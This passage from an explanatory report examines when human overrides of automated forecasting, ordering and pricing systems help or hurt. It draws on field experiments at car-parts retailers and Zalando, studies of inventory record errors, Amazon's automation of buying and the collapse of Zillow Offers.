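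Here *p* is the share of parts that would sell, and *h* and *f* are the shares of good and bad parts that the actual machine recommends. Setting the expression to zero gives a threshold of about 33 percent for the better machine and 65 percent for the worse one. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the buyer doubts a better machine forever at or below the first threshold, and may come to trust a worse one above the second. Between the two thresholds, the buyer eventually reaches the right conclusion about either machine.

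ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* therefore points out that frequent overriding does not always mean distrust. The work may keep people from learning how good the machine is. The car-parts retailer could well be below the first threshold, since an average store has room for about 25,000 of nearly half a million parts.

However, the buyer in the model overlooks a clue, which is the number of parts recommended. When 20 of 100 parts are good, the better machine recommends 26 and the worse one would recommend 38. An analyst who knew roughly how many to expect from each could tell them apart by counting recommendations, without seeing any of the missing outcomes, but still couldn't say which vetoes had been mistakes.

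### Forecast value added

Changes to forecasts are easier to judge than changes to prices or product ranges, because a company can compare the old and new forecasts with what customers bought. Forecast value added is the reduction in forecast error from one step of the forecasting process to the next. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The company records a naive forecast, which often repeats the last period's sales, then the system's forecast, then each department's revision. Once sales are in, it calculates the error at every step.

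Here is an example for a fresh product that the shop can't keep from one week to the next:

| Week | Demand | Naive forecast | System's forecast | After the planner's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 115 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 110 | 125 |
| 3 | 90 | 120 | 100 | 115 |
| 4 | 130 | 90 | 115 | 135 |
| Average error | | 25 | 10 | 12.5 |

The system's forecast is 15 units more accurate than the naive forecast, but the planner's overrides reduce that gain by 2.5 units. On this evidence, the company would ask the planner to stop overriding the system.

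Doherty objects that the method rewards accuracy without regard to money, and the example supports this. Suppose a missed sale costs $4, a leftover unit costs $1, and the shop orders exactly the forecast amount. The system's forecasts lead to 30 missed sales and 10 leftover units, which cost $130. The planner's forecasts are less accurate, but they lead to 50 leftover units and no missed sales, which cost $50, or $80 less.

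The shop could do without the planner's changes if it added 15 units of safety stock to every system forecast. It would then have 40 leftovers and no missed sales, at a cost of $40. The planner was making up for missing safety stock, much as the British retailer's staff had entered stock levels and called them forecasts. Forecast value added correctly showed that the planner's forecasts were worse, but the shop also needed to look at how it turned forecasts into orders.

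Doherty's other main objection is that the method can't separate insight from luck. If marketing raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales rise for some other reason, marketing gets the credit. Doherty concludes that changes are only ever lucky or unlucky, which goes too far because luck tends to even out over hundreds of changes. Michael Gilliland, who popularised the method, also warned against judging anyone on a single period. Doherty favours automated forecasting in the critique, which first appeared on the website of Lokad, a planning software company.

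Recorded sales understate demand when a product sells out, which can make a bad override look perfect. If a planner cuts a correct forecast of 30 ready meals to 20 and the shop sells all 20, the planner's measured error is zero and the system's is 10. The company has to estimate the lost sales or leave those days out of the comparison.

Across the European retailer's 30 million forecasts, planners did not improve accuracy on average. Khosrowabadi and colleagues found that planners made large increases more often than large cuts, but the increases were often inaccurate and the cuts were generally better. These findings agree with the older British data, although the retailer's planners were adjusting forecasts from modern machine learning.

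Findings differ on where people help most. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment in which human changes helped most for long-term forecasts with low uncertainty and least for short-term forecasts with high uncertainty. But at the car-parts retailer, managers' judgement was more valuable when demand was volatile. The decisions may be too different to compare, since choosing a store's range is a slower process than forecasting next week's sales.

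### Before and after automation

There appear to be no public data on how one firm's override rate changed when its system moved from advisory to automatic mode. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* comes closest because it studies how an automatic ordering system affects store managers, but its abstract gives no before-and-after override rates. The Zara data cover seven clearance campaigns over three and a half years, but managers made the final decision throughout.

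Even a company with complete records could misread how its override rate changes after automation. Suppose planners used to see 100,000 proposed orders a night and changed 5,000 of them. After automation they see only the 4,000 that the exception rules hold back, and they change 800. The override rate has risen from 5 to 20 percent of the orders they see, but fallen from 5 to 0.8 percent of all orders. The company can't tell from either figure how many of the 96,000 unseen orders planners would have changed, or whether those changes would have helped.

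The log may also miss some overrides because planners intervene earlier. If the planner deletes the cancelled chair promotion before the system generates the order, instead of cutting the order afterwards, the company records one fewer override.

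## Experiments that switched human overrides off

A company can measure what overrides are worth by letting its staff override as usual and then ignoring a random share of their decisions. Because chance alone determines which overrides take effect, a difference in profit too large to be luck must come from the overrides. Researchers have run such experiments with car parts and clothes, and found that overrides sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

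### Overriding the recommendation

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts for *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article from George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer, describes the set-up. The retailer's tool forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history, and flagged parts that sold too little to justify keeping them on the shelf. The company's buyers, called merchants in the study, could reject a flag and keep the part, and they did so more than half the time.

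In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed these overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

The average combines opposite effects on new and old parts. The merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent for growth-stage parts, which are new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority of the range.

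A new part has no sales history, so the tool has little data to forecast from, but a merchant can ask around. While a car is under warranty, the dealer usually does the repairs and buys the parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch, so those manufacturers see demand for a new part well before an independent retailer does. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers exchange this kind of news all the time. This is strictly private information, and it loses most of its value once the part has sold for a few years and the tool's data include the same facts.

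It is less clear why merchants did harm with older parts. A customer whose car won't start will buy elsewhere if the part is missing, so merchants may remember lost sales more vividly than parts that went unsold. Stock in this business turns over only about once a year, so excess parts can sit for a long time.

Merchants may not have known where their judgement helped most. At the car-parts retailer described by FM magazine, which may be the same company, the odds of an override were only 10 percent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. The average override rate was 48 percent, so the difference was about two percentage points.

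### Overriding the forecast

Five years later, a second experiment produced the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a chain of spare-parts shops where merchants could change the demand forecast before it went into the inventory algorithm. The merchants' adjustments raised profit by 4.92 percent on average compared with full automation.

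In the experiment, 24 merchants managed 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers. According to the online appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, the gain held in seven alternative calculations, including ones with higher and lower costs of holding stock and one without the most extreme 2 percent of results. Another version left out parts with no sales, which removed about nine in ten of the 454,252 observations. That share indicates how rarely most spare parts sell in any one store and how little data a forecasting model has to learn from.

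### When an adjustment improves a forecast

The appendix also derives a condition for when adjustments make forecasts better. Let *ε* be the model's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let *η* be the merchant's adjustment. After the adjustment, the forecast misses by *ε* + *η*. The variance of that error, which measures how widely it scatters, is

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

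The first term on the right is the scatter that the model's forecast had anyway. The adjustment reduces the total only if the other two terms add up to less than zero, so the condition is

cov(*ε*, *η*) < −½ var(*η*).

The covariance between the model's errors and the merchants' adjustments is negative when merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut forecasts that are too high. But the adjustments also add scatter of their own, so they reduce the error variance only when the covariance is below minus half the variance of the adjustments. Suppose the model is 10 units too low on one part and 10 too high on another, so its error variance is 100. A merchant who raises the first forecast by 15 and cuts the second by 15 leaves errors of 5 each way, and the variance falls to 25. The covariance is −150, below the limit of −112.5. A merchant who raises the first by 25 and cuts the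 second by 25 also moves both forecasts in the right direction, but leaves errors of 15 each way, and the variance rises to 225. The covariance is then −250, above the limit of −312.5.

In the experiment, the adjustments had a variance of 2,361.16, so the covariance had to be below −1,180.58. It was −2,064.82. The net change in the error variance was

2,361.16 − 2 × 2,064.82 = −1,768.48,

a clear improvement.

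Dividing the covariance by the variance of the adjustments gives about −0.87. Roughly, when merchants raised a forecast by 100 units, the model had been 87 units too low on average. Anything above 50 would have met the condition. Cadahia Delgado's rule for price changes has the same threshold of one half, for the same mathematical reason. Taken together, the merchants adjusted by almost exactly the right amount, so the company would have gained little by discounting their changes. The best single weight would have shrunk every adjustment to 87 percent of its size, and the variance would then have fallen by 1,806 instead of 1,768.

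People can also improve forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, but a company doesn't need merchants for that, since a formula can add or subtract the average error. Here, increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the average adjustment was only 0.32 units, even though a typical adjustment was nearly 50 units in size. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from knowing which forecasts were wrong and in which direction.

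### Where the gain lay

The condition applies to the adjustments as a whole, so a few very good ones can satisfy it even if many are poor. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the SKUs by gross margin (units sold times margin per unit) in the year before the trial and estimated the effect of overrides in each tenth of the ranking.

| SKUs by gross margin in the previous year | Share of total gross margin | Share of the net gain from overrides |
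|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Second | 21.0% | 31.1% |
| Third | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Fourth to sixth | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Seventh to ninth | 2.5% | −9.7% |
| Lowest tenth | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The two highest tenths account for 97.3 percent of the gain. Overrides lost money in the seventh to ninth tenths, although the evidence for the ninth is weak. Effects in the fourth to sixth tenths and in the lowest tenth are too small to distinguish from zero.

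Among established products, merchants overrode SKUs in the low-margin half almost as often as those in the high-margin half (79 percent compared with 82 percent). Their adjustments were somewhat larger in the high-margin half, at 17 percent of the forecast compared with 13 percent. If merchants had adjusted only the 30 percent of SKUs with the highest margins, their overrides would have earned the company about 7 percent more, on these estimates. That group was chosen using the results, so a company that tried this would probably gain a bit less, but its merchants would still save time.

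Merchants were better at forecasting high-margin products, presumably because they looked at them more closely, so the larger sums at stake were not the only reason overrides were profitable there. Their adjustments reduced the average squared error by 29 percent in the high-margin half and increased it in the low-margin half, though that increase could have been due to chance.

The same split explains why adjusted and unadjusted forecasts of established products were equally accurate overall. Merchants made the forecasts of high-margin products better and those of low-margin products worse, so the effects on accuracy cancelled out. The adjustments still had a net benefit for profit, because a high-margin product earns far more than a low-margin one. A company that measured only accuracy would have missed that benefit. Revilla and colleagues compared three levels of human involvement across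 about 1,888 SKUs but measured only forecast accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show which level was most profitable.

Growth products again gained the most from merchants' adjustments, which cut the average squared error for these products by 61 percent, from a very high starting point. But the trial included only 521 growth products, or 3 percent of all SKUs.

### Why one trial found a loss and the other a gain

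In the first trial, the merchants overrode the tool's recommendation, while in the second they changed a number that the algorithm used to make its own decision.

Suppose keeping a certain brake part in a store costs $10 a year, and each sale earns $15 before that cost. The part is worth stocking if it sells more than two-thirds of a unit a year. The model forecasts annual sales of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 units in three stores, so it recommends removing the part from the first two. A merchant has heard from the manufacturer that demand will be 50% higher. If the merchant can only accept or reject the removals, and rejects them, the part stays in all three stores. If the merchant instead raises the forecasts by 50%, they become 0.45, 0.75 and 1.35, and the algorithm keeps the part in the second and third stores but still removes it from the first. The merchant contributes the same knowledge in both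 cases, but in the second the algorithm uses it to calculate whether each store should stock the part.

Most overrides in the first trial also went in one direction, with merchants keeping parts that the tool had proposed removing. A general reluctance to drop products would therefore have produced thousands of overrides. In the second trial, merchants could move forecasts up or down, and the average adjustment was close to zero.

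The mix of new and old products doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because established parts dominated both trials. If overrides had been as harmful on those parts in the second trial as in the first, the overall result should have been negative again. Instead, merchants gained a good deal on established high-margin parts and lost very little on established low-margin ones.

This makes the change of input a plausible explanation, but the two trials can't prove it. The first randomised stores, whereas the second appears to have randomised products. The tools may have improved between the trials, and the merchants may have learned. It also isn't certain that both trials took place at the same company. George Mason University reported in 2021 that Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning more experiments with the original retailer, and the later paper's keywords include automotive spare parts,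 but a different chain could fit that description. To settle the matter, a company would have to randomly assign merchants to two groups and, over the same period, let one group change the forecast and the other change the recommendation.

The university's article had already suggested a similar division of labour, in which merchants would choose which products to carry, since their contacts help with that, and the algorithm would decide how to distribute the stock among stores.

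### How Zalando lets people change a price

In both car-parts trials, merchants had a say before the system's decision took effect. At Zalando, the algorithm's price applies unless someone changes it, which makes the company a better guide to automatic mode. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, describe the weekly process:

1. A model forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts.
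2. An optimiser chooses a discount between 0 and 70 percent. It aims for the highest profit that is compatible with a revenue target and with guardrails on the weekly price change and the total discount.
3. Category managers, each responsible for a small part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, see the result and can propose a different discount.
4. Pricing managers in each country approve or reject the proposals.

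In the last step, pricing managers decide on batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's targets, not whether each override makes sense, so they will approve a bad discount on one pair of boots if the average for boots looks right.

The category managers' overrides can only lower a price. A manager sets the same discount for a product in every country because adjusting it country by country would take far too long, whereas the algorithm sets a separate price for each country. If a coat sells poorly in Spain and well in Norway, the manager's discount clears the Spanish stock but loses revenue in Norway.

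These overrides made up about 7 percent of all daily price observations. The products they applied to brought in about 15 percent of revenue but only 7 percent of profit.

Huelden and colleagues used the company's own forecasts to rank the overrides from worst to best. For each product in each country, they compared the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price. The manager's price can have the higher predicted margin, even though the optimiser used similar forecasts, because guardrails limit the optimiser's choices and managers can cross those limits. If the predicted margin is higher at a 40 percent discount than at 20, but the guardrail allows only 20, a manager who enters 40 will get a good rank.

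### Blocking the overrides

In the first experiment, Zalando included only the half of overrides with the worst predicted margins, because blocking those seemed least risky. The sample covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. The company assigned similar products to the same group, so that blocking a discount on one dress would not push customers towards a discounted dress in the other group. For 15 days, it applied the managers' discounts in one group and ignored them in the other. The managers didn't know about the experiment.

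The second experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries and covered about 650,000 products. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its rank. The table shows how blocking affected the products that had an override, with the 95 percent margin of error for profit in brackets.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worst-ranked half only | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% (±58) |
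| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (±17) |
| Second experiment: results for the worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (±19) |
| Second experiment: results for the better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% (±22) |

The 237 percent figure is less dramatic than it looks because Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss that these products would have made with the managers' discounts, and that base was small. When they split the products into two groups by rank, the base was a profit in one group and a loss in the other. Under this method, a change from a €100 loss to a €137 profit would be a rise of 237 percent.

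The second experiment suggests a much smaller benefit. Blocking the worse half of overrides raised profit by an estimated 11 percent, and the true effect may well be zero. Both experiments used the same ranking rule, but the discounts were deeper in the first, where blocking them raised prices by 30 percent, compared with 14 percent in the second. The experiments also took place in different countries. A company that wants to copy the policy should plan for a result closer to the second.

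The clearest evidence in favour of human overrides comes from the better half of managers. Blocking their overrides reduced profit by about a third, so they had been earning the company money by changing the automatic prices. Because blocking raised profit in the other half, the overall effect of blocking every override was not statistically significant. The range for that effect runs from a loss of about 29 percent to a gain of about 4 percent, so on balance the overrides were more likely to have helped than hurt. A simpler comparison that ignores the products' sales before the trial puts the loss from blocking at 30 percent, but the blocked group may have been less profitable to begin with.

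Across the whole range, including products nobody had overridden, profit fell 3.6 percent, again within the margin of error. Prices across the range even fell slightly when Zalando blocked the human discounts. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm, which balances the overall price level, made up for the missing discounts by lowering other prices. An override on one product can therefore affect the automatic prices of others.

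### What the ranking selects

The ranking resembles the idea of refusing order cuts made soon after a stockout, but it relies on a profit forecast instead of a known human bias. It also takes little extra work, since Zalando already had the forecasts. The results suggest that a company can often tell good overrides from bad ones before they take effect.

It is harder to say what managers contribute to the good overrides. Huelden and colleagues believe that guardrails account for the pattern. They argue that the best overrides occur when a manager who knows fashion goes beyond a guardrail and the forecast supports the deeper discount. Although the manager and the forecast are both imperfect, in this view their agreement justifies a discount that the company wouldn't let either set alone. But if the forecast already supported the deeper discount, Zalando might have earned much of the same profit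 by loosening the guardrail, without any manager. Testing this would require comparing the managers' discounts with discounts beyond the guardrail that the algorithm chose by itself, which the two experiments did not do.

The short duration of these experiments also favours the algorithm. Suppose a shop has 100 coats that cost it €38 each. At the manager's discounted price of €40, it sells all of them and earns €200. Without the discount, the price is €52, and the shop sells 35 coats and earns €490. Blocking the discount looks better after two weeks, but if the shop has to clear the other 65 coats at €33 at the end of the season, it loses €325 on them and finishes with €165. Category managers often propose discounts because they expect to be left with too much stock. An experiment that stops after 13 or 15 days counts the margin lost to such a discount but misses most of the benefit.

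Zalando has since introduced a new pricing algorithm for sales events such as Black Friday, which take up about 35 percent of the year. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 tests of it. In 2023 and 2024, the company compared the algorithm's prices with those from the previous method, in which staff modified the older system's discounts by hand. The new algorithm raised profit by 6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 11 percent) and did not significantly change revenue. It now makes most of the algorithmic pricing decisions for these events.

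The new prices came from a better-suited model as well as from less human editing, so this is not another test of overrides. The old system forecast week by week, while demand in a sale can jump from one day to the next. The role of staff also changed. The system now calculates several complete sets of discounts, each giving a different weight to revenue now and profit later, and staff choose one set instead of correcting thousands of prices. Birr and colleagues describe the system as decision support, with people still accountable for the financial result.

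### Rare failures and other gaps

These experiments measure what overrides are worth on ordinary days. They offer almost no evidence about what overrides are worth when a broken data feed or a sudden change in the world makes the system badly wrong, which may be the main reason a company keeps the veto. If a serious failure happens at random once every two years on average, a 15-day experiment has about a 2 percent chance of including one. Even the 12-month car-parts trial would have had only about a 40 percent chance, and a single failure would be little evidence of how often people would stop future ones.

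The omission can reverse the conclusion. Suppose overrides cost a company €1 million a year through needless changes but prevent a €10 million loss once every five years on average. The veto is then worth a net €1 million a year. Yet about four out of five one-year trials would contain no failure, and each of those would lead the company to conclude that it should abolish the veto. If a failure did occur during a trial, managers would presumably override the system by calling off the experiment.

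Zalando's ranking is weak in such a case because it judges overrides with the forecasts that people may be trying to correct. In an unusually warm autumn, for example, the model might still expect strong demand for winter coats. A category manager who sees that nobody is buying them might enter a 40 percent discount. According to the faulty forecast, the discount gives up margin on coats that would have sold anyway, so the override ranks very badly and a filter would block it. The filter works well as long as the model is roughly right, but it is likely to block the most important overrides when the model fails. The experiments did not cover the opposite failure, a price that is far too low, because category managers could not raise prices. Zalando itself seems to see a need for people here, since Birr and colleagues say that staff must be able to intervene by hand in unforeseen circumstances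 such as the 2020 pandemic.

People may intervene least when the system performs worst, as store managers did in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*. The researchers call this a compliance trap, because the managers' discretion was most valuable then.

The lost-order experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* comes closer to testing a failure. In a classroom, 69 participants managed stock for three products, and orders went missing in one of the three games. The researchers scored each arrangement by the profit it earned.

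| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordering algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| AI agent using the algorithm, alone | 0.482 |
| The same agent, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the agent and the algorithm | 0.534 |

People added value when they made the final decision on each order, but giving the agent only occasional guidance worked no better than leaving it alone. The researchers caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could change this. Participants often noticed the missing orders when the agent did not, but they were watching a single product and approving every order, unlike a planner with 100,000 automatic orders a night.

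The field trials have a related limit, because merchants and category managers kept reviewing products throughout and the company ignored only some of their decisions. The trials therefore compare overrides by people in full practice with no overrides. They don't show how good the overrides would be after two years in which people had rarely made any, or how managers would behave once they knew about a filter. Some might stop proposing discounts that the filter usually blocks, even in the occasional week when they could see that the forecast was wrong.

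## Who finds the errors, and how late

If nobody stops a wrong order before it leaves the company, someone usually finds out later, perhaps when the delivery doesn't fit in the back room. By then the system may have repeated the mistake many times. Suppose a wrong setting costs each of a chain's 200 shops €50 a day. If a planner finds it after one day, the loss is €10,000. If shop staff report it after a week, the loss is €70,000, and if it first shows up in the accounts after 90 days, the loss is €900,000.

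### From data checks to the accounts

Some errors get past every early check because each check covers only part of the process. Suppose an orange juice supplier starts packing 24 cartons to a case instead of 12, and nobody updates the system. The store needs 90 cartons, so the system orders eight cases, which it counts as 96 cartons, and 192 arrive.

A data check tests the inputs before the system calculates anything, and it accepts the figure of 12 because many products come in cases of 12. An anomaly detector compares the order with earlier ones and does not flag eight cases as unusual. The planner sees 96 cartons on the screen, which is the right amount, and the supplier receives a routine order. The first person with a real chance of noticing is the clerk who unpacks the delivery. If the clerk only confirms that eight cases have arrived, the system adds 96 cartons to the stock record,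 and the other 96 are in the store but not in the record. The company may then learn of the mistake from an invoice for twice as much juice, or from the amount the store throws away.

| Finder | When | Errors likely to surface | Errors likely to slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Before the calculation | Missing or impossible inputs, such as negative stock | Wrong inputs that look plausible |
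| Anomaly detectors | Before the decision takes effect | Sudden departures from the past | Mild errors, and errors as old as the data |
| Planners | Before the cutoff, if the case reaches them | Conflicts with private information, such as a cancelled promotion | Anything that looks normal on the screen |
| Suppliers | Between order and shipment | Orders they can't fill, or far outside the usual range | Ordinary orders that the shop doesn't need |
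| Warehouse and shop staff | From delivery onward | Surpluses, gaps on the shelf, goods the shop can't use | Prices that are wrong but not absurd |
| Customers | When they shop | Empty shelves, prices that seem too high | Surpluses in the back room |
| Accounts | Weeks or months later | Write-offs, low margins, stock that doesn't sell | Sales that the shop never made |

Suppliers and customers can see things the company can't, but they gain from some of its errors. A supplier has little reason to query an order twice the usual size, and a customer who finds a €400 coat priced at €40 will probably buy it without comment. Customers who find an empty shelf often leave without telling anyone.

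The accounts show the size of a write-off but not its cause. They may show that a chain wrote off €30,000 of juice last quarter, but someone still has to trace the loss to an incorrect case size. The accounts don't record lost sales.

### Stock that exists only in the records

Wrong stock records are hard to catch early because the system's figures can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) compared records with physical counts in 11 stores of an upmarket British supermarket chain. The comparison covered about 24,000 SKUs and nearly 140,000 records, one for each product in each store. Only 35 percent of the records were correct, while 39 percent showed more stock than the store had and 25 percent showed less.

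Most of the errors were small, with a median of three units where the record was too high and four where it was too low. But an error of three units is enough to stop orders for a slow-selling product. Suppose a store reorders a brand of mustard when its stock falls below two jars. The record shows three jars, but the shelf is empty because they were stolen or broken. There are no jars left to sell, so the record stays at three and the system never orders more. Researchers call this inventory freezing.

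A planner who opens the mustard's page sees three jars in stock, a reorder point of two, no recent sales and no order proposal. The product looks unpopular. If the forecasting model treats the lack of sales as a lack of demand, it lowers the forecast, and the absence of orders looks more reasonable every week. Even a planner with plenty of time and full authority to override the system would leave this product alone, because nothing looks wrong and there is no order to veto.

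Someone who looks at the shelf can see the problem at once, which gives store staff an advantage over a planner at head office. In Afresh's strawberry example, the staff could check the back room before ordering. In the 11 stores, full counts were about 150 days apart on average, ranging from 91 to 244. An error that arises at a random moment in a 150-day interval lasts 75 days on average before the next count, if no one notices it earlier.

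Rekik and colleagues also tried to measure what the errors cost. They chose two similar city-centre stores where all stock had been counted about six months earlier, and had the stock in one of them counted again. Sales fell in both stores over the next two months, but less in the store with corrected records. The difference was about 11 percent of sales.

That figure comes from a single pair of stores, so a new competitor near one of them could have distorted it. It is also far above an earlier estimate by DeHoratius and Raman, which Rekik and colleagues cite. DeHoratius and Raman simulated frozen stock at a large American retailer and estimated lost sales at about 1 percent, which they considered a lower bound. The true loss may well lie between the two estimates.

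Rekik and colleagues attribute the whole gain to products whose records had shown too much stock, as one would expect if freezing is the cause. But their evidence for this is weaker than for the overall gain, because they compare those products with others only after the count. Fast-selling products tend to have more errors, so the products with overstated stock might have outsold the rest anyway.

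Software can help people decide where to look for errors. Rekik and colleagues describe a 2016 field experiment in which a model flagged products that had gone suspiciously long without a sale, and staff then checked the shelves. Sales rose, although the experiment covered only eight products. Records were slightly more accurate for products that were often on promotion, perhaps because staff watch promoted goods more closely.

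But people who correct records also make mistakes. A 1960 study of an American government supply facility, also cited by Rekik and colleagues, traced around 80 percent of the discrepancies to the procedures for correcting them. For example, a clerk who counts the shelf but misses a box in the back room may replace an accurate figure with a wrong one.

### Amazon takes its hands off the wheel

At Amazon, vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's detergent to put in each warehouse, when it should arrive and what to pay for it. Most of what the public knows about how their work was automated comes from current and former employees. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, traces the automation to 2012, when senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do these tasks.

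Employees called the first effort Project Yoda. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, told Kantrowitz that textbook methods worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, while Amazon had 20 million. The methods failed on products that people buy only occasionally. Herbrich's team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of human buyers. Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon put them into the vendor managers' software as advice.

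In 2015 the project became Hands off the Wheel, and Amazon moved from using forecasts as advice toward letting the system act automatically. According to TheWrap, senior managers set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that should happen without human involvement. The company discouraged manual changes, and some required approval from the manager of the whole product category.

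*Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said Amazon's vendor managers could at first easily override the automated system. If a brand told its vendor manager about a coming advertising campaign, the manager could raise the order. As the algorithms proved accurate, Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes. Anyone who made one had to justify it, and the pressure to automate made people reluctant to try.

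By then, software also handled much of the negotiation. A supplier that wanted to offer a short-term "lightning deal" logged into a portal instead of calling its vendor manager. The portal determined whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many units it would buy.

Amazon's public account is much more general. In the statement Bloomberg quotes, the company said it was adding automation and creating jobs to serve customers better, and had been standardising the tools it offers to brands and resellers. Herbrich said that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handled between 10,000 and 100,000, but an Amazon spokesperson told Kantrowitz that these numbers were only an example.

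Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the algorithm was "a better model", and the other former employees don't describe the change as a disaster. Asking managers for a reason may also have improved the remaining overrides. Overrides based on vague feelings have a poor record, and they are harder to explain than a larger order for an advertising campaign.

The automation targets probably weakened the veto more than the requests for reasons did. An override based on reliable information lowers the automated share as much as a pointless one, so a vendor manager judged by that share has a reason to let a bad order through. No public data show how many good overrides Amazon lost this way, or whether the remaining ones became more accurate.

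### Fifty-eight thousand colours

Amazon's best-known error from this period was in the data. According to another excerpt from Kantrowitz's book in TheWrap, the forecasting system was failing on some basic fashion products, including white socks. Herbrich found this hard to believe, since few products should be easier to forecast, and ordered a review of the inputs. The system contained 58,000 colour categories, many of them caused by misspellings and unusual spellings. After Amazon standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal.

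The excerpt doesn't explain how the spellings caused the damage, but one likely way is that they split up the sales history. If customers buy 1,000 pairs of white socks and the database has 20 spellings of "white", a model that treats each spelling as a separate colour has an average of 50 sales per colour to learn from, instead of 1,000.

This discovery came from a senior manager who knew that sock sales are steady and had the authority to order a review, not from a rule or detector. A vendor manager with a working veto might have noticed the strange sock orders sooner and corrected them, but would have had to correct them again after every run. Another manager would have had the same trouble with T-shirts. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that vendor managers once decided how many units to buy and now need the skill to work out which inputs are wrong.

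The story omits what the errors cost and how long the forecasts had been wrong, so readers can't tell how late the discovery was. It also comes from Herbrich, who led the automation, not from an Amazon report on the incident.

Amazon has since tried to automate part of this checking. In a 2022 conference talk, *Anomaly Detection in Automated Buying Systems*, Amazon employees Bishop and Mital describe buying software that takes inputs from more than 100 other systems. It produces hundreds of billions of recommendations a year, far too many for people to check.

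The detectors compare current data with past data as the software makes its decisions. They are meant to stop "egregious automated buys" and help the company react faster to large-scale changes in inputs or outputs. The software places its orders at "the last responsible moment", so it can use the latest data, but this leaves little time for a person to object.

A detector that looks for departures from the past would be good at catching a supplier cost that drops from $10 to 10 cents overnight. It would probably have missed the misspelled colours if they had built up over years, because the history would have contained the same errors. The summary of the talk gives no figures on how many bad orders the detectors stop.

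### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs a popular American property website that publishes an automatic estimate of each home's value, called the Zestimate. In 2018 it began buying homes through Zillow Offers, which made quick cash offers, renovated the homes and resold them. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024), a teaching case for business students, describes how the company gradually removed people from its pricing.

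At first, two groups of people adjusted the model's price before a purchase. The algorithm estimated a home's value, and pricing experts checked the bid and adjusted it to local conditions. If the seller accepted, a renovation team estimated the repairs and subtracted their cost from the final bid.

Rich Barton became Zillow's chief executive in February 2019 and set a goal of $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years. To reach it, Zillow would have to buy and sell roughly 15,000 homes a quarter. After two years of falling far short, the company launched Project Ketchup in early 2021 to speed up its buying. For some homes, it used the Zestimate as its cash offer. Zillow stopped its pricing experts from changing the algorithm's valuations and asked the experts to stop questioning them.

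| Period | Homes bought | Homes sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 686 | 177 |
| 2019 | 6,512 | 4,313 |
| 2020 | 4,162 | 5,337 |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 9,680 | 3,032 |

In those two quarters of 2021, Zillow bought 8,367 more homes than it sold. On November 2 it announced that it would close the business and lay off about a quarter of its workforce. Gudigantala and Mehrotra, citing Zillow's financial reports, put the third-quarter loss at $421 million, or $381 million before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Their figures for the fall in Zillow's stock market value that week are inconsistent, at 37 percent in one place and 80 percent in another. The property magazine The Real Deal reports a fall of 32 percent in its article *Humans vs machines*.

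### The model or the managers

Barton blamed the forecasts, writing that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. That explanation has some merit. The Zestimate had a median error of 2.4 percent for homes on the market and about 7.5 percent for others, but Zillow measured it against the sale price on the day of the sale. A company that resells homes needs to know what a house will sell for months later, after repairs of uncertain length, and the published figures don't measure that.

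Gudigantala and Mehrotra instead attribute much of the damage to managers. To win more sellers, Zillow sometimes raised its bids many thousands of dollars above the algorithm's price, a practice it called "offer calibration". It also cut its fee to 1 percent, while its competitor Opendoor charged 5 percent. Zillow's competitors avoided losses on this scale in the same housing market. On a call with analysts, Zillow's chief financial officer said the company had decided it "needed to increase our acquisition pace", according to The Real Deal.

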